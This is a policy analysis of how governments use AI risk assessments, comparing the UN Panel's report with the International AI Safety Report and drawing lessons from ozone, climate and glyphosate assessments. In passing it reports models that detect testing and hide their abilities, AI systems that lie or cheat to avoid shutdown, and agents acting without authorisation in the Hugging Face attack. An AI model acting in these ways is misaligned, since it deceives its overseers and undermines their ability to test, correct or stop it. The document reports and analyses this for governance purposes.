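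The discussions were the obvious place to ask the questions that the plenary had no time for. The United Nations said more than 30 Panel members were due to be in Geneva, enough for several in every room. But civil society groups reported in the Global Network Initiative's *Civil Society Read Out Report* (2026) that governments and other participants had few chances to talk to each other directly.

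Sources disagree on how many people attended the Dialogue. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published* gives 163 country delegations, more than 3,000 participants and over 60 ministers. The EU's diplomatic service counted more than 170 countries and 4,200 people. Global Network Initiative's *Reflections on the Inaugural UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026) gives 2,200 people from over 100 countries. Differences between the number who registered and the number who came may explain some of the gap. The meeting was large even by the lowest figure, but attendance is little evidence of whether anyone used the report.

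The Dialogue's co-chairs, Egriselda López of El Salvador and Rein Tammsaar of Estonia, wrote a Co-Chairs' Summary, which came out weeks later. On 31 July, civil society groups were still telling them what it should include.

In the Summary, López and Tammsaar identified four areas of "emerging convergence", which UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* reproduces. They are the likeliest starting point for the next meeting. Set beside what the experts had presented, they look like this:

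| What the experts told the plenary | In the four areas of convergence |
|---|---|
| Access to AI brings little benefit without skills, data and institutions | Taken up: countries need "capacity, not access alone" |
| Today's AI is too risky for children | Taken up in general terms, as protection from "AI-related harms" |
| A few companies and countries control the most advanced AI | Changed to "persistent divides" between countries, with no mention of companies' power |
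| AI serves only a handful of more than 7,000 languages | Reduced to the word "linguistic" in a list of implications |
| Nobody can guarantee that AI will follow instructions | Left out |
| Some models can tell when they are being tested and hide their abilities | Left out |
| False claims by AI can persuade people as well as true ones | Left out |

The findings on development and children remained, but the technical findings on safety were reduced to a phrase about weighing opportunities against risks. The change from concentration to divides also matters, because a divide calls for money and training for the countries that are behind but doesn't raise the question of what to do about the companies. That question is harder for a meeting of governments to agree on.

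López and Tammsaar were recording what delegates seemed to agree on, so a missing finding could mean that delegates disputed it or never discussed it. Safety had its own three-hour session, so a lack of time can't be the whole explanation. A better explanation is that governments arrived with other priorities. The organisers had collected over 1,500 written submissions before the meeting, and Tanner and colleagues report that governments were the only group to put capacity-building first, while most others put safety first. The Summary is much what one would expect from those submissions, which people had sent in before the Panel published anything.

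The civil society groups had wanted the co-chairs to take up the Panel's doubts about whether existing liability law can hold AI companies to account. They also asked for a working group to act on the Panel's warning that AI can erode people's shared sense of reality. The four areas include neither request.

For the May 2027 meeting, the co-chairs could list the Panel's ten or so main findings in an annex and write "agreed", "disputed" or "not discussed" beside each. This would take an afternoon, would not commit anyone to a policy, and would show the Panel which findings it had failed to communicate.

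### The Safety Report at the summits

The Safety Report doesn't have even a guaranteed hour. The host of each AI summit decides how much attention it gets.

In Seoul in May 2024, 27 governments and the EU agreed to work on thresholds for severe AI risks. The interim edition had come out four days earlier, too late to have prompted the negotiation, although some of the officials may have seen drafts.

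The first full edition of the Safety Report appeared 12 days before the Paris summit of February 2025. In the summit's statement, the signatory governments praised the earlier summits and looked forward to the UN's planned scientific panel, but did not mention the report. Britain, which had commissioned the report, did not sign, and neither did the United States.

The second edition came out shortly before the New Delhi summit in February 2026. In June, India's delegate described the summit to the General Assembly in terms of access to AI's benefits and a larger role for developing countries. Those were India's priorities as host, much as investment and opportunity had been France's at the Paris summit.

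A summit host could fix this cheaply by holding a question-and-answer session with the Safety Report's authors and publishing governments' replies. Switzerland will have the next chance to do this when it hosts the 2027 summit in Geneva.

### Asking before deciding: the ozone panels

Governments have built much stronger links than these. Under the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty that phases out chemicals harmful to the ozone layer, member states put questions to standing expert panels and get answers before they vote. One of them, the Technology and Economic Assessment Panel, includes engineers and managers from the industries that make or use the chemicals. It works on a yearly cycle:

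1. At their annual meeting, usually in autumn, governments adopt a decision that contains a question and a deadline.
2. The panel sets up a task force of people who know the subject.
3. The task force reports to a working group of all the member states in the middle of the next year. Delegates question the experts and say what they still need.
4. The experts revise the report in time for the next annual meeting, where governments decide what to do.

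In May 2018, for example, scientists reported that emissions of CFC-11, a gas used to make insulating foam, had been rising for several years, although countries were supposed to have stopped producing it by 2010. That November, governments asked the panels where the gas could be coming from. The governments received preliminary answers by July 2019 and the technology panel's final report by November. Panel members who understood foam production could judge which uses could plausibly explain the emissions. Meanwhile, other researchers traced a large part of the increase to eastern China, where the authorities tightened enforcement. By 2019 global emissions had fallen sharply.

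Most of the credit for that belongs to the scientists who measured the air and to Chinese inspectors. The panels gave governments a shared account of the possible sources, so they could argue about enforcement instead of chemistry.

Industry members may have a product to sell, and the Protocol's governments require them to disclose their interests. The format also limits the damage from bias, because rival companies and other governments can check the answer to a question such as "which alternatives to this chemical are on sale, and at what price?"

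This method is harder to apply to AI because the Global Dialogue makes no decisions. The ozone treaty has binding limits, so its governments know which decisions are coming and what they need to find out first. The Dialogue could still copy the treaty's timetable. If delegates in New York agreed on three questions in May 2027, the UN Panel could send them draft answers by the autumn, take their follow-up questions at one of its hearings in the General Assembly, and publish the final answers as thematic briefs.

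A published list of questions and answers would help small delegations more than another speech. It could include some of the questions from June. The United Arab Emirates asked whether the report would cover people with disabilities, and Nepal asked how to encourage data centres to use renewable energy. The co-chairs had dozens of questions to deal with and answered neither in the room, but the president of the General Assembly had said that written replies were possible.

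### Talking for two years: the structured expert dialogue

The ozone method works well for narrow questions. In 2010, governments in the UN climate talks agreed to review a much broader one, whether their goal of limiting warming to 2°C was good enough. They conducted the review from 2013 to 2015 through a "structured expert dialogue".

Andreas Fischlin of Switzerland and Zou Ji of China facilitated the Structured Expert Dialogue. At each session, experts gave short presentations on part of the question, delegates questioned them at length, and the facilitators wrote up the exchange. The sessions followed the publication of the IPCC's new volumes, so delegates could question the scientists who had written them. About 70 experts took part over the two years.

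The facilitators concluded in their final report in May 2015 that governments should treat 2°C as a limit to defend, not as a safe level of warming, and that less warming would be preferable. A month later, delegates could not agree on what to do with this conclusion. But in December, governments promised in the Paris Agreement to keep warming "well below" 2°C and to pursue efforts to limit it to 1.5°C.

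The dialogue was only one reason for that promise. Small island states had been campaigning for 1.5°C for years, and the final bargain was political. The dialogue gave the island states a clear conclusion from a process in which their opponents had also questioned the scientists. After two years of asking about the evidence, delegates could hardly claim that nobody had explained it. The climate convention later used a similar format for its global stocktake.

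In Geneva, the experts had one hour for seven subjects. The second Global Dialogue could instead spend half a day on a single finding, and a good candidate is that AI does not reliably follow instructions. Judging by Bengio's speeches, the experts cared about this finding most, but it was missing from the areas of convergence. Delegates should also have many questions about it after the Hugging Face attack.

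### How requests return to the experts

In its July report, the UN Panel says that it will take account of the Dialogue's outcomes and is ready to take on tasks set by member states. It can regularly hear what member states want at the Dialogue and at hearings in the General Assembly. Negotiators raised the limit on these hearings from one a year to two in June 2025, according to Digital Watch.

Participants in a discussion reported by Tanner and colleagues pointed out that the Panel's members have a three-year term, but the Dialogue currently has a mandate for only one more meeting. If governments let that mandate lapse after the New York meeting, the Panel would keep writing reports for a meeting that no longer takes place.

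Governments could also use requests to steer the experts. Ressa told the General Assembly in June that governments, companies and civil society were watching the Panel closely, and that this interest was healthy. She distinguished it from interference, which she said the Panel guarded against with continuing disclosure of members' interests and strict limits on who could attend meetings or see documents. Those safeguards keep outsiders away from the drafts, but they don't help when a government that already knows what answer it wants makes a request openly at a public hearing.

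Often the wording gives it away. Each of these requests from June assumes part of its answer, and each could become a real question:

| Request | What it assumes | A question with an open answer |
|---|---|---|
| EU: a brief on AI's "positive contribution" to development | The effect is positive | What effect has AI had on development, and where? |
| South Korea: establish where the case for global governance lies | There is a case | Which AI risks can national rules not handle alone? |
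| Morocco: name the AI gap and say how to close it | The remedy is known | Which measures have narrowed the gap, and by how much? |
| India: devote equal attention to opportunities | The evidence is evenly balanced | For which uses is there good evidence of benefit? |

These governments were not necessarily trying to dictate a finding. Diplomats talk like this, and developing countries had reason to fear a report that was only about risks. The experts can handle such requests by publishing the question they received alongside the one they will answer.

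An observer who wants to know whether governments are asking or dictating could look for these signs:

- The Panel publishes each request with the name of the government that made it, before the experts start writing.
- The experts sometimes refuse a request or reword it, and say why.
- Requests change which subjects the Panel covers. If a conclusion on an old subject changes as well, the experts can point to new evidence.
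- The government that asked is not paying for the brief, or the Panel says so if it is.
- Some governments get answers that they plainly dislike.

The last sign is the hardest to fake but takes several years to appear. A single flattering answer proves nothing, because the evidence may support it.

A match between a request and a later brief is also weak evidence that the request led to the brief. In June the EU asked for briefs on the environment and on children. Ressa replied that the Panel had already discussed both, so publishing them would not show that the EU had influenced the choice. The EU also asked for a brief on cybersecurity, and the Panel's first brief dealt with the Hugging Face attack, but the attack itself is the more likely reason for that choice. In future briefs, the Panel could state at the top who requested the brief and when.

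## Drawing on several assessments instead of one

A government that wants to check a finding by the UN Panel can consult other assessments. The Safety Report covers many of the same topics, the OECD collects data on AI, and several governments have institutes that test models. Delegates therefore have to decide how much weight to give each source and what to do when two conflict.

### The case for one report and the case for several

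If all 193 UN member states start from the same document, their delegates can argue about what to do instead of whose figures to use. With five documents, a minister who opposes new rules can quote the mildest passage on risk from any of them, while her opponents quote the most alarming one. A large ministry will also find such passages faster than a lone diplomat who has time to read only one report.

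Bommasani gives another reason to prefer a single process. He thinks parallel work is generally useful, even when redundant, but can harm an attempt to form a scientific consensus. Separate groups working to different timetables may produce only fragments of a collective view.

On the other hand, a second assessment makes errors easier to catch. The IPCC's false date for the disappearance of the Himalayan glaciers stood for almost three years, and another team that went back to the original measurements would probably have found the mistake sooner. Separate assessments can also run on different schedules, with a quick report on new models and a slower one on AI in schools or farming. Anyone who wants to distort the findings would have to influence more than one team.

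Relying on one report is also risky because it may stop being published. The General Assembly could end the UN Panel's work after its 2027 review, and Bommasani wrote in 2025 that President Trump's remarks at the UN might already have jeopardized the Panel's role. The Safety Report depends on the British government's continued support. If either ended, governments would still have the other.

Governments benefit most from a shared document when they are negotiating, but separate assessments are most useful while scientists are still working out what is true. Governments could get much of both benefits by keeping the assessments separate and agreeing on one public record of where they conflict.

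### The Carnegie and Oxford plan

In July 2024, before the UN had a panel, the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, an American think tank, and Oxford University's AI Governance Initiative held a workshop on how a UN report and the Safety Report might fit together. *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks* (Pouget, Dennis and colleagues, 2024) set out a plan the following month. Robert Trager, one of the main contributors, later helped write the proposal for a council of 40 states that could amend the UN Panel's text.

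They argued that no single institution could do the whole job, because the job's goals conflict. A report only about the dangers of advanced AI would frustrate countries that care more about sharing in the benefits, but a broader report would take longer and give governments more to disagree about. Ireland's representative had already complained that the tone of the interim Safety Report was "excessively negative". Similarly, independent scientists can work quickly, but governments more readily accept findings that they helped write.

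Pouget and colleagues therefore wanted two reports with different strengths. The table compares their plan with what exists now.

| | UN report as planned | UN Panel in 2026 | Independent report as planned | Safety Report in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | A wide range of risks and benefits | Opportunities, risks and impacts, except military ones | Risks from advanced AI | Capabilities and risks of general-purpose AI |
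| Timing | A cycle of several years | Yearly, with briefs in between | At least yearly | About yearly, with updates in between |
| Who settles the text | Scientists and governments together | The experts | Independent academics | The chair |
| Host | The UN | The UN | A permanent international organisation | The British government |

Governments followed the plan on subject matter but not on control of the text. They rejected an IPCC-style process, so the UN Panel is closer to the UN's scientific committee on atomic radiation (UNSCEAR). Scientists on that committee report to the General Assembly, and governments review their drafts without approving them. Pouget and colleagues considered this model but thought it would work less well for AI, because radiation science is relatively stable, the committee does not address economic benefits or safety standards, and only 31 countries sit on it.

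They also warned that a purely scientific UN report might dilute the material on AI's risks without gaining the political acceptance that comes from involving governments. They were partly right, since the UN Panel covered its wider subject in about 60 pages, less than a third of the Safety Report's length. But the Panel didn't play down the dangers, and its summary mentions "catastrophic outcomes". It also has some political standing because the General Assembly appointed its members.

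Pouget and colleagues expected the independent report to be faster than the UN Panel, but the Panel responded to the Hugging Face attack with a brief in only about two months. Governments therefore have two expert-led assessments on similar schedules, with less division of labour than planned.

#### A home for the Safety Report

Pouget and colleagues considered three permanent hosts for the independent report. They rated the OECD strong on competence, but it has only 38 mostly wealthy members and usually needs all of them to agree. They rated the International Science Council, a non-governmental organisation that brings scientific bodies together, strong on independence and global reach, but it often gets its funding project by project. They rated the network of government AI safety institutes weak on global reach but strong at withstanding political disputes.

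That last rating now looks too high. The United States was a leading member of the network, and about 18 months later it declined to back the second Safety Report. Britain still hosts the report, though Pouget and colleagues had suggested this only until another process was ready.

#### Links between the two reports

The plan also called for a formal but limited connection. Under a memorandum of understanding, the UN would publicly request the independent report every year as an input to its own work. The two organisations could observe each other's meetings, hold joint events and share some advisers or staff.

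Pouget and colleagues saw dangers in going further. If the independent report had to wait for a UN decision, a dispute among governments could delay it. Pressure to harmonise findings could lead its authors to change a conclusion to reach agreement. And if the UN based its account of advanced AI on one outside report, states that had no part in that report might feel excluded and reject the UN's account as well.

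Neither organisation appears to have announced such a memorandum. In its *FAQ*, the United Nations says the Panel complements existing work and contrasts the Panel with "one-off reports or time-limited initiatives". The contrast doesn't fit the Safety Report, which has had two full editions. Delegates who receive both reports have no official explanation of how they relate.

### Consensus at a conference, comparison between models

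Two later proposals describe preparatory work scientists could do for assessments. Bommasani wants NeurIPS, a leading AI research conference, to organise an effort to build consensus among researchers on questions that matter for policy. More than 16,000 people attended in person in 2024, which means far more scientists could take part than any author team could include. He would begin with small pilots based on the IPCC's practice of reaching reasoned agreement through repeated discussion instead of votes. Where researchers could not agree, they would describe the uncertainty and the competing interpretations.

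Bommasani accepts that NeurIPS depends heavily on money from the AI industry, but thinks the conference can handle this in much the same way as it handles conflicts of interest in peer review. The comparison is weak, because a conference can easily replace a reviewer but not its main sponsors. AI researchers are also the wrong group to settle whether amateurs could grow a virus or what will happen to wages. NeurIPS would be better suited to technical questions, such as whether current tests can detect a model that hides its abilities. Bommasani would leave the Safety Report to synthesise evidence and communicate any consensus, so his process could provide material for the assessments without competing with them.

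*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) recommends several parallel efforts to estimate risk. A risk model here is a structured calculation of how likely a harm is and how bad it would be. The paper draws on a workshop with 22 experts, mainly about cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and loss of control. The participants increasingly agreed that the field needs several models, because different decisions call for different calculations. For example, a regulator needs a cautious upper estimate to judge whether a system has crossed a danger threshold, but can often use a rough ranking to choose between safeguards.

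Jackson and colleagues argue that confidence in an estimate should rise when models with different assumptions give similar results. If the results diverge, researchers learn which assumptions matter most. Suppose one model estimates the yearly damage from AI-assisted cyberattacks at $1 billion and another at $20 billion, but both rank the same defence as the most effective. A minister can buy that defence first without knowing which figure is right, although she still needs to know how much to spend.

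Weather forecasters use Bayesian model averaging to combine models, giving more weight to those that have predicted past events well. This would be hard to do for AI catastrophes because there are almost no past events to score the models against. Simply comparing assessments is more realistic for now. But agreement between models, or between assessments, is good evidence only if they could have been wrong in different ways.

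### What is available and how it overlaps

Governments have at least five kinds of input to draw on.

| Input | What it adds | Main limit | Overlap with the others |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN Panel | A broad report for all UN member states | No published rules on evidence | Cites the Safety Report and the OECD |
| Safety Report | More detail on general-purpose AI | Fewer countries take part | Uses OECD scenarios and shares a leader with the UN Panel |
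| OECD | Economic data, incident records and company reporting | Mostly wealthy members | Supplies evidence to both AI reports |
| Government AI institutes | Direct tests of advanced models | Few countries have one | Britain's helps run the Safety Report's secretariat |
| Science academies | Experts from fields outside AI | Uncertain funding and less access to companies | Their members can also write for or advise the other bodies |

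Some of the overlap comes from people with roles in both AI assessments, such as Yoshua Bengio and Amandeep Gill.

More of the overlap between assessments comes from shared sources. In its July report, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI cites the 2026 Safety Report in at least seven places. The reference list includes it twice, as a website and as a preprint, so a reader counting references would take it for two sources. The Panel credits it, at least in part, for two of the seven main takeaways in its findings chapter. One is that AI can behave in ways that diverge from human goals. The other is the evidence dilemma, the problem that evidence about AI may come too late to act on.

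The UN Panel also uses OECD work on incidents, disinformation and competition in the market for AI infrastructure. The Panel's figures on how training and prompting make AI more persuasive come from a study co-written by researchers at Britain's AI Security Institute. A delegate who consulted the Panel, the Safety Report, the OECD and the British institute would therefore get far fewer than four independent opinions.

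Circular citation could make this worse. If the next Safety Report cites the UN Panel for the evidence dilemma, the two reports will seem to confirm each other, even though the Panel took the idea from the Safety Report.

### How much four reports are worth

A simple formula shows why overlap matters. Suppose that *n* equally reliable reports estimate the same quantity. Each report's error has variance σ², and the errors of any two reports have correlation *r*. A mistake in one report gives no clue about mistakes in another if *r* is 0, while all the reports make the same mistakes if *r* is 1.

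The average of the *n* estimates has an error variance of σ²(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)/*n*. The average of *m* fully independent reports would have a variance of σ²/*m*. The two are equal when

*m* = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

so *m* is the effective number of independent reports.

| Reports | Effective number at *r* = 0 | At *r* = 0.2 | At *r* = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 1.7 | 1.2 |
| 4 | 4 | 2.5 | 1.3 |
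| 10 | 10 | 3.6 | 1.4 |

With a correlation of 0.7, four reports are equivalent to only 1.3 independent ones, and six more would raise that to just 1.4. However many reports are added, the effective number cannot exceed 1/*r*, which is about 1.4 when the correlation *r* is 0.7. Reducing the correlation to 0.2 would make the original four equivalent to 2.5 independent reports. A government would therefore do better to fund a new kind of evidence, such as a survey of employers in countries that nobody has studied, than another review of the same papers.

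Nobody has measured *r* for AI assessments, and it would differ from claim to claim. The UN Panel and the Safety Report should count as roughly one source on the evidence dilemma, but the Panel drew on specialised research about AI in African languages, so its findings on that topic probably owe much less to the Safety Report. Because the formula concerns shared errors, agreement alone is no reason to discount two teams' findings. Both may be right, and their agreement is weaker evidence only if they relied on the same data, methods or people.

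#### One person at the head of both

Bengio's double role probably raises the correlation between the two reports. He has the final say over the Safety Report, and although he is only one of 40 members of the UN panel, as co-chair he has more influence than most over what it discusses. If he misjudges a risk, the mistake could enter both reports. He might also find it awkward to publish two conflicting conclusions within a few months, and so feel pressure to harmonise them even if nobody asked him to.

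His role also has advantages, because he knows what each team has covered and can point out a contradiction that comes from careless wording. There is little sign that he forced the two texts to agree. For example, only the Safety Report includes a future in which AI progress stalls.

Two precautions would keep most of the advantages. The two secretariats could publish the names of everyone who worked on both reports. When the reports conflict, Maria Ressa could speak for the UN Panel and another senior author for the Safety Report, so that Bengio would not have to reconcile his own two reports.

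### The global stocktake as a model

Climate negotiators have already tried to combine many assessments in one process, the global stocktake under the Paris Agreement. The first one ran from 2021 to 2023 and had four main stages:

1. *Admissible inputs.* In 2018 governments agreed on a list of acceptable sources. It included IPCC reports, national reports, work by UN agencies and other international organisations, and submissions from governments, businesses and campaign groups.
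2. *Technical dialogue.* Delegates and experts discussed the inputs at three meetings in Bonn and Sharm el-Sheikh between June 2022 and June 2023. They met in round tables and small groups and did not negotiate a text.
3. *Synthesis.* The dialogue's two co-facilitators, Farhan Akhtar of the United States and Harald Winkler of South Africa, wrote a report on their own responsibility. They published it in September 2023 with 17 key findings.
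4. *Political phase.* Governments negotiated a decision at the climate conference in Dubai that December.

The organisers accepted many kinds of input and received more than 170,000 pages. This gave small organisations a chance to be heard, but no delegation could read it all. Many contributors also relied on the IPCC, so the number of documents was a poor measure of the amount of independent evidence.

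The facilitators condensed this material into a report of fewer than 50 pages. A reader could learn the broad conclusion about, say, climate finance, but would struggle to find out which submissions disagreed about it and why. Some detail had to be lost, but a public list of the main disagreements would have preserved the most useful part of it.

Governments then weakened one of the most important findings. Akhtar and Winkler had written that reaching net zero emissions required countries to phase out all unabated fossil fuels (those burned without capturing the carbon dioxide). More than 100 countries wanted a phase-out in the final decision, but Saudi Arabia and other oil exporters resisted. Governments settled on "transitioning away from fossil fuels in energy systems" and added that "transitional fuels" could play a role. They did keep the IPCC's finding that limiting warming to 1.5°C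 requires cutting emissions by 43% between 2019 and 2030.

The facilitators had published their report three months before the decision, so anyone could compare the two and see what had changed. The Global Dialogue had no intermediate document on the evidence, only a Co-Chairs' Summary of what delegates seemed to agree on. The stocktake's most useful feature for AI is therefore that it separated technical synthesis from negotiation. Its two-year timetable and almost unlimited inputs are less suitable.

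### How to compare reports that conflict

When two assessments seem to contradict each other, a reader can look for the cause in this order:

1. *Question.* Did the authors define the subject in the same way, and write about the same people, products and period?
2. *Evidence.* Did they use the same studies, and did one team have access to data that the other did not?
3. *Date.* When did each team stop accepting new evidence?
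4. *Judgement.* Did they weigh the same evidence differently?

Judgement comes last because readers can identify it only after ruling out the other three. If they start with judgement, they may take sides in a disagreement that doesn't exist.

#### Glyphosate in 2015

In 2015, two organisations reached opposite-sounding conclusions about glyphosate, the world's most widely used weedkiller. In March, the International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC), part of the World Health Organization, classified it as "probably carcinogenic to humans". In November, the EU's food safety authority, EFSA, concluded that it was unlikely to pose a carcinogenic hazard to humans.

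IARC and EFSA had partly asked different questions. IARC considered both glyphosate itself and the products that farmers spray, which contain other chemicals. EFSA assessed glyphosate alone, because the EU approves active ingredients centrally and leaves individual products to national authorities. IARC asks only whether something can cause cancer (hazard), not how likely it is to do so at ordinary levels of exposure (risk), while EFSA also set safe levels of exposure. But EFSA's conclusion about cancer was also about hazard, so the distinction between hazard and risk, which people often use to explain the whole dispute, can't fully explain it.

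The two bodies also reviewed different evidence. IARC considers only publicly available studies, while EFSA also used unpublished studies that manufacturers had to submit. EFSA therefore had more animal data, but outsiders could not fully check it.

Some of the disagreement was about judgement. In a few experiments, male mice that received more glyphosate developed more tumours of certain kinds. IARC's experts gave weight to these trends. EFSA's experts put more weight on comparisons between each dose group and untreated animals, and on how often such tumours appeared in other experiments. They did not think glyphosate was the cause. IARC called the evidence from human studies "limited", and EFSA called it "very limited". These differences mattered much more than the eight months between the two conclusions.

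Campaigners quoted IARC, while manufacturers quoted EFSA. Almost 100 scientists urged the European Commission to disregard EFSA's conclusion, which EFSA defended. In 2016 a joint panel of the World Health Organization and the UN's food agency found that glyphosate was unlikely to cause cancer through people's diet. The panel had asked about residues in food and IARC had not, so they were answering different questions, even though one part of the World Health Organization seemed to contradict another. In 2017 EU governments renewed glyphosate's approval for five years, instead of the 15 the Commission had first proposed.

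Officials needed to know which assessment fitted their decision. IARC's review was more relevant to workers who spray the products, and the joint panel's was more relevant to limits on residues in bread. A joint statement would not have helped, because a compromise such as "possibly carcinogenic" would have misreported both organisations' findings. That phrase is also the name of a lower category in IARC's system.

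### Two AI reports on three claims

The same method works for the Safety Report of February 2026 and the UN Panel's report of July.

| Claim | Safety Report | UN Panel | Main difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of control | Current systems lack the necessary capabilities but are improving in relevant areas | The risk grows as agents gain more freedom, and reliable ways of keeping control are lacking | Question |
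| Biological misuse | Some developers could not rule out that their models would help novices make weapons | AI is lowering the expertise needed, but the extent of the risk is poorly understood | Judgement, though the Panel's evidence is unclear |
| Jobs | No effect on overall employment so far, but some signs of weaker demand for early-career workers | A relative fall for young workers in exposed US jobs, almost no effect in Denmark, and no clear overall conclusion | Small, with much shared evidence |

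#### Loss of control

The Safety Report defines loss of control more narrowly than the UN Panel does. In the Safety Report, it means that AI systems operate outside anyone's control and people have no clear way to regain it. The UN Panel writes more loosely about losing control of "one or more AI agents". The attack on Hugging Face would count under the UN Panel's wording, because OpenAI's agents did things that nobody had authorised, but not under the Safety Report's definition, because people could still stop the agents. A minister who missed this difference could easily read the Safety Report as reassuring and the UN Panel's report as alarming.

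In its July report, the Panel cites a 2015 paper to support its statement that methods for controlling highly autonomous systems remain underdeveloped, and a 2024 survey to support its claim about AI systems that lie and cheat to avoid being shut down. Both claims may still be true, but a reader who prefers the July report because it is newer would be relying partly on older evidence.

The Safety Report and the UN Panel may also judge the danger differently. The Safety Report states that current systems do not pose the danger, and the UN Panel made no such statement. Without a common definition, readers cannot tell whether the Panel's members would disagree.

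#### Biological misuse

The UN Panel and the Safety Report address similar but not identical questions about biological weapons. The Panel's entry covers only people and groups acting outside governments, because its mandate excludes military uses. The Safety Report limits its scope by type of AI, not by type of user. A delegate worried about a state weapons programme therefore cannot treat the Panel's omission of such programmes as a finding about them.

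The Panel words one point more strongly than the Safety Report. It writes that "studies show" the expertise threshold falling, while the Safety Report describes only what some developers' tests failed to rule out. The Panel does not cite these studies, so readers cannot tell whether it had better evidence or judged the same evidence differently.

More reviews of existing papers would not resolve this. Jackson and colleagues expect that researchers may have to recruit people to attempt relevant tasks with and without AI. They also warn that reliable comparisons are becoming harder to make, because AI is entering ordinary work in ways that are not obvious. The UN Panel can tell governments that such a trial is missing, though it can't commission one.

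#### Jobs

The two reports differ least on jobs, but this agreement isn't strong confirmation because both relied on much the same small group of studies, including research on young American workers and on Danish workplaces. If the correlation between their errors were 0.9, two reports would provide only as much evidence as about 1.05 independent reports.

The UN Panel goes further and links the contrast between the United States and Denmark to their institutions. This may be right, but the studies also differ in what they measured and when. The American figure compares young workers with others, while the Danish researchers studied a wider range of ages in selected occupations and used earlier data. An assessor would need to compare the same age groups over the same period before crediting Danish institutions.

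The Panel warns that most evidence on AI and jobs comes from advanced economies, large firms and formal work, and may not apply where two-thirds of the world's workers live. In Latin America, the jobs most exposed to generative AI are concentrated among urban, educated workers with formal employment. A labour minister in a country with a large informal economy would learn more from the Panel's account of these gaps than from the reports' agreement about rich countries.

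### An intake procedure

The Global Dialogue could use a public register to compare assessments without merging them. Its co-chairs would appoint two facilitators, one from a developed country and one from a developing country, who had worked on neither AI report. The facilitators would then take these steps:

1. *Invite inputs.* They accept assessments that are open to the public and name their authors, funders and evidence cut-off. Confidential reports stay out, though their owners may publish a version for the register.
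2. *Choose the claims.* Governments and authors propose claims that matter for decisions, and the facilitators select about ten. They publish the rejected proposals with reasons, because whoever picks the claims has considerable power.
3. *Copy the wording.* They record each finding exactly as its authors published it, with the page and date.
4. *Trace the evidence.* They identify the original studies and mark assessments that depend on the same ones. A report that merely repeats another does not count as separate support.
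5. *Sort the differences.* They label each conflict as one of question, evidence, date or judgement. If they can't tell, they write "unclear" and say what information is missing.
6. *Ask the authors.* Each team has two weeks to correct mistakes in its entry and reply to the other. Neither has to change its finding.
7. *Publish before negotiations begin.* Delegates receive the register at least a month before they meet and can question both teams in the same session.

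An entry on loss of control might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Safety Report, February 2026 | Current systems lack the capabilities for a lasting loss of control but are improving |
| UN Panel, July 2026 | The risk of losing control of one or more agents grows as they gain freedom |
| Type of difference | Question, because only the Safety Report limits the term to losses with no clear way back |
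| Shared evidence | The UN Panel cites the Safety Report on AI behaviour that diverges from human goals |
| Newer evidence | The Hugging Face attack of July 2026, which neither report covers |
| What could narrow the gap | A common definition, then separate estimates for temporary and lasting loss |

The facilitators may explain a conflict between the two teams but may not write compromise wording to resolve it. If one team later changes its mind, the facilitators keep the old entry and add the new one with its date and the evidence behind the change. Readers can then tell whether two assessments now agree more closely because of new research or for some other reason.

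Listing a weak report beside a strong one in a register could make the two look equal. The evidence field reduces this risk, and the facilitators could also leave out any finding whose authors cannot identify a source. They should do so openly, because a government might otherwise suspect them of removing a view they disliked.

Delegates could still quote only the finding that suits them, but the same page would contain the conflicting finding and the reason for the difference, so another delegation could respond immediately. If negotiators then adopted wording that matched neither assessment, they could record in the register that the choice was political.

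For the New York meeting in May 2027, the facilitators could start with existing reports and add the UN Panel's new findings when they appear. If those arrive only a few days beforehand, as they did in Geneva, the facilitators could mark the new entries as provisional and give the authors their two weeks after the meeting.
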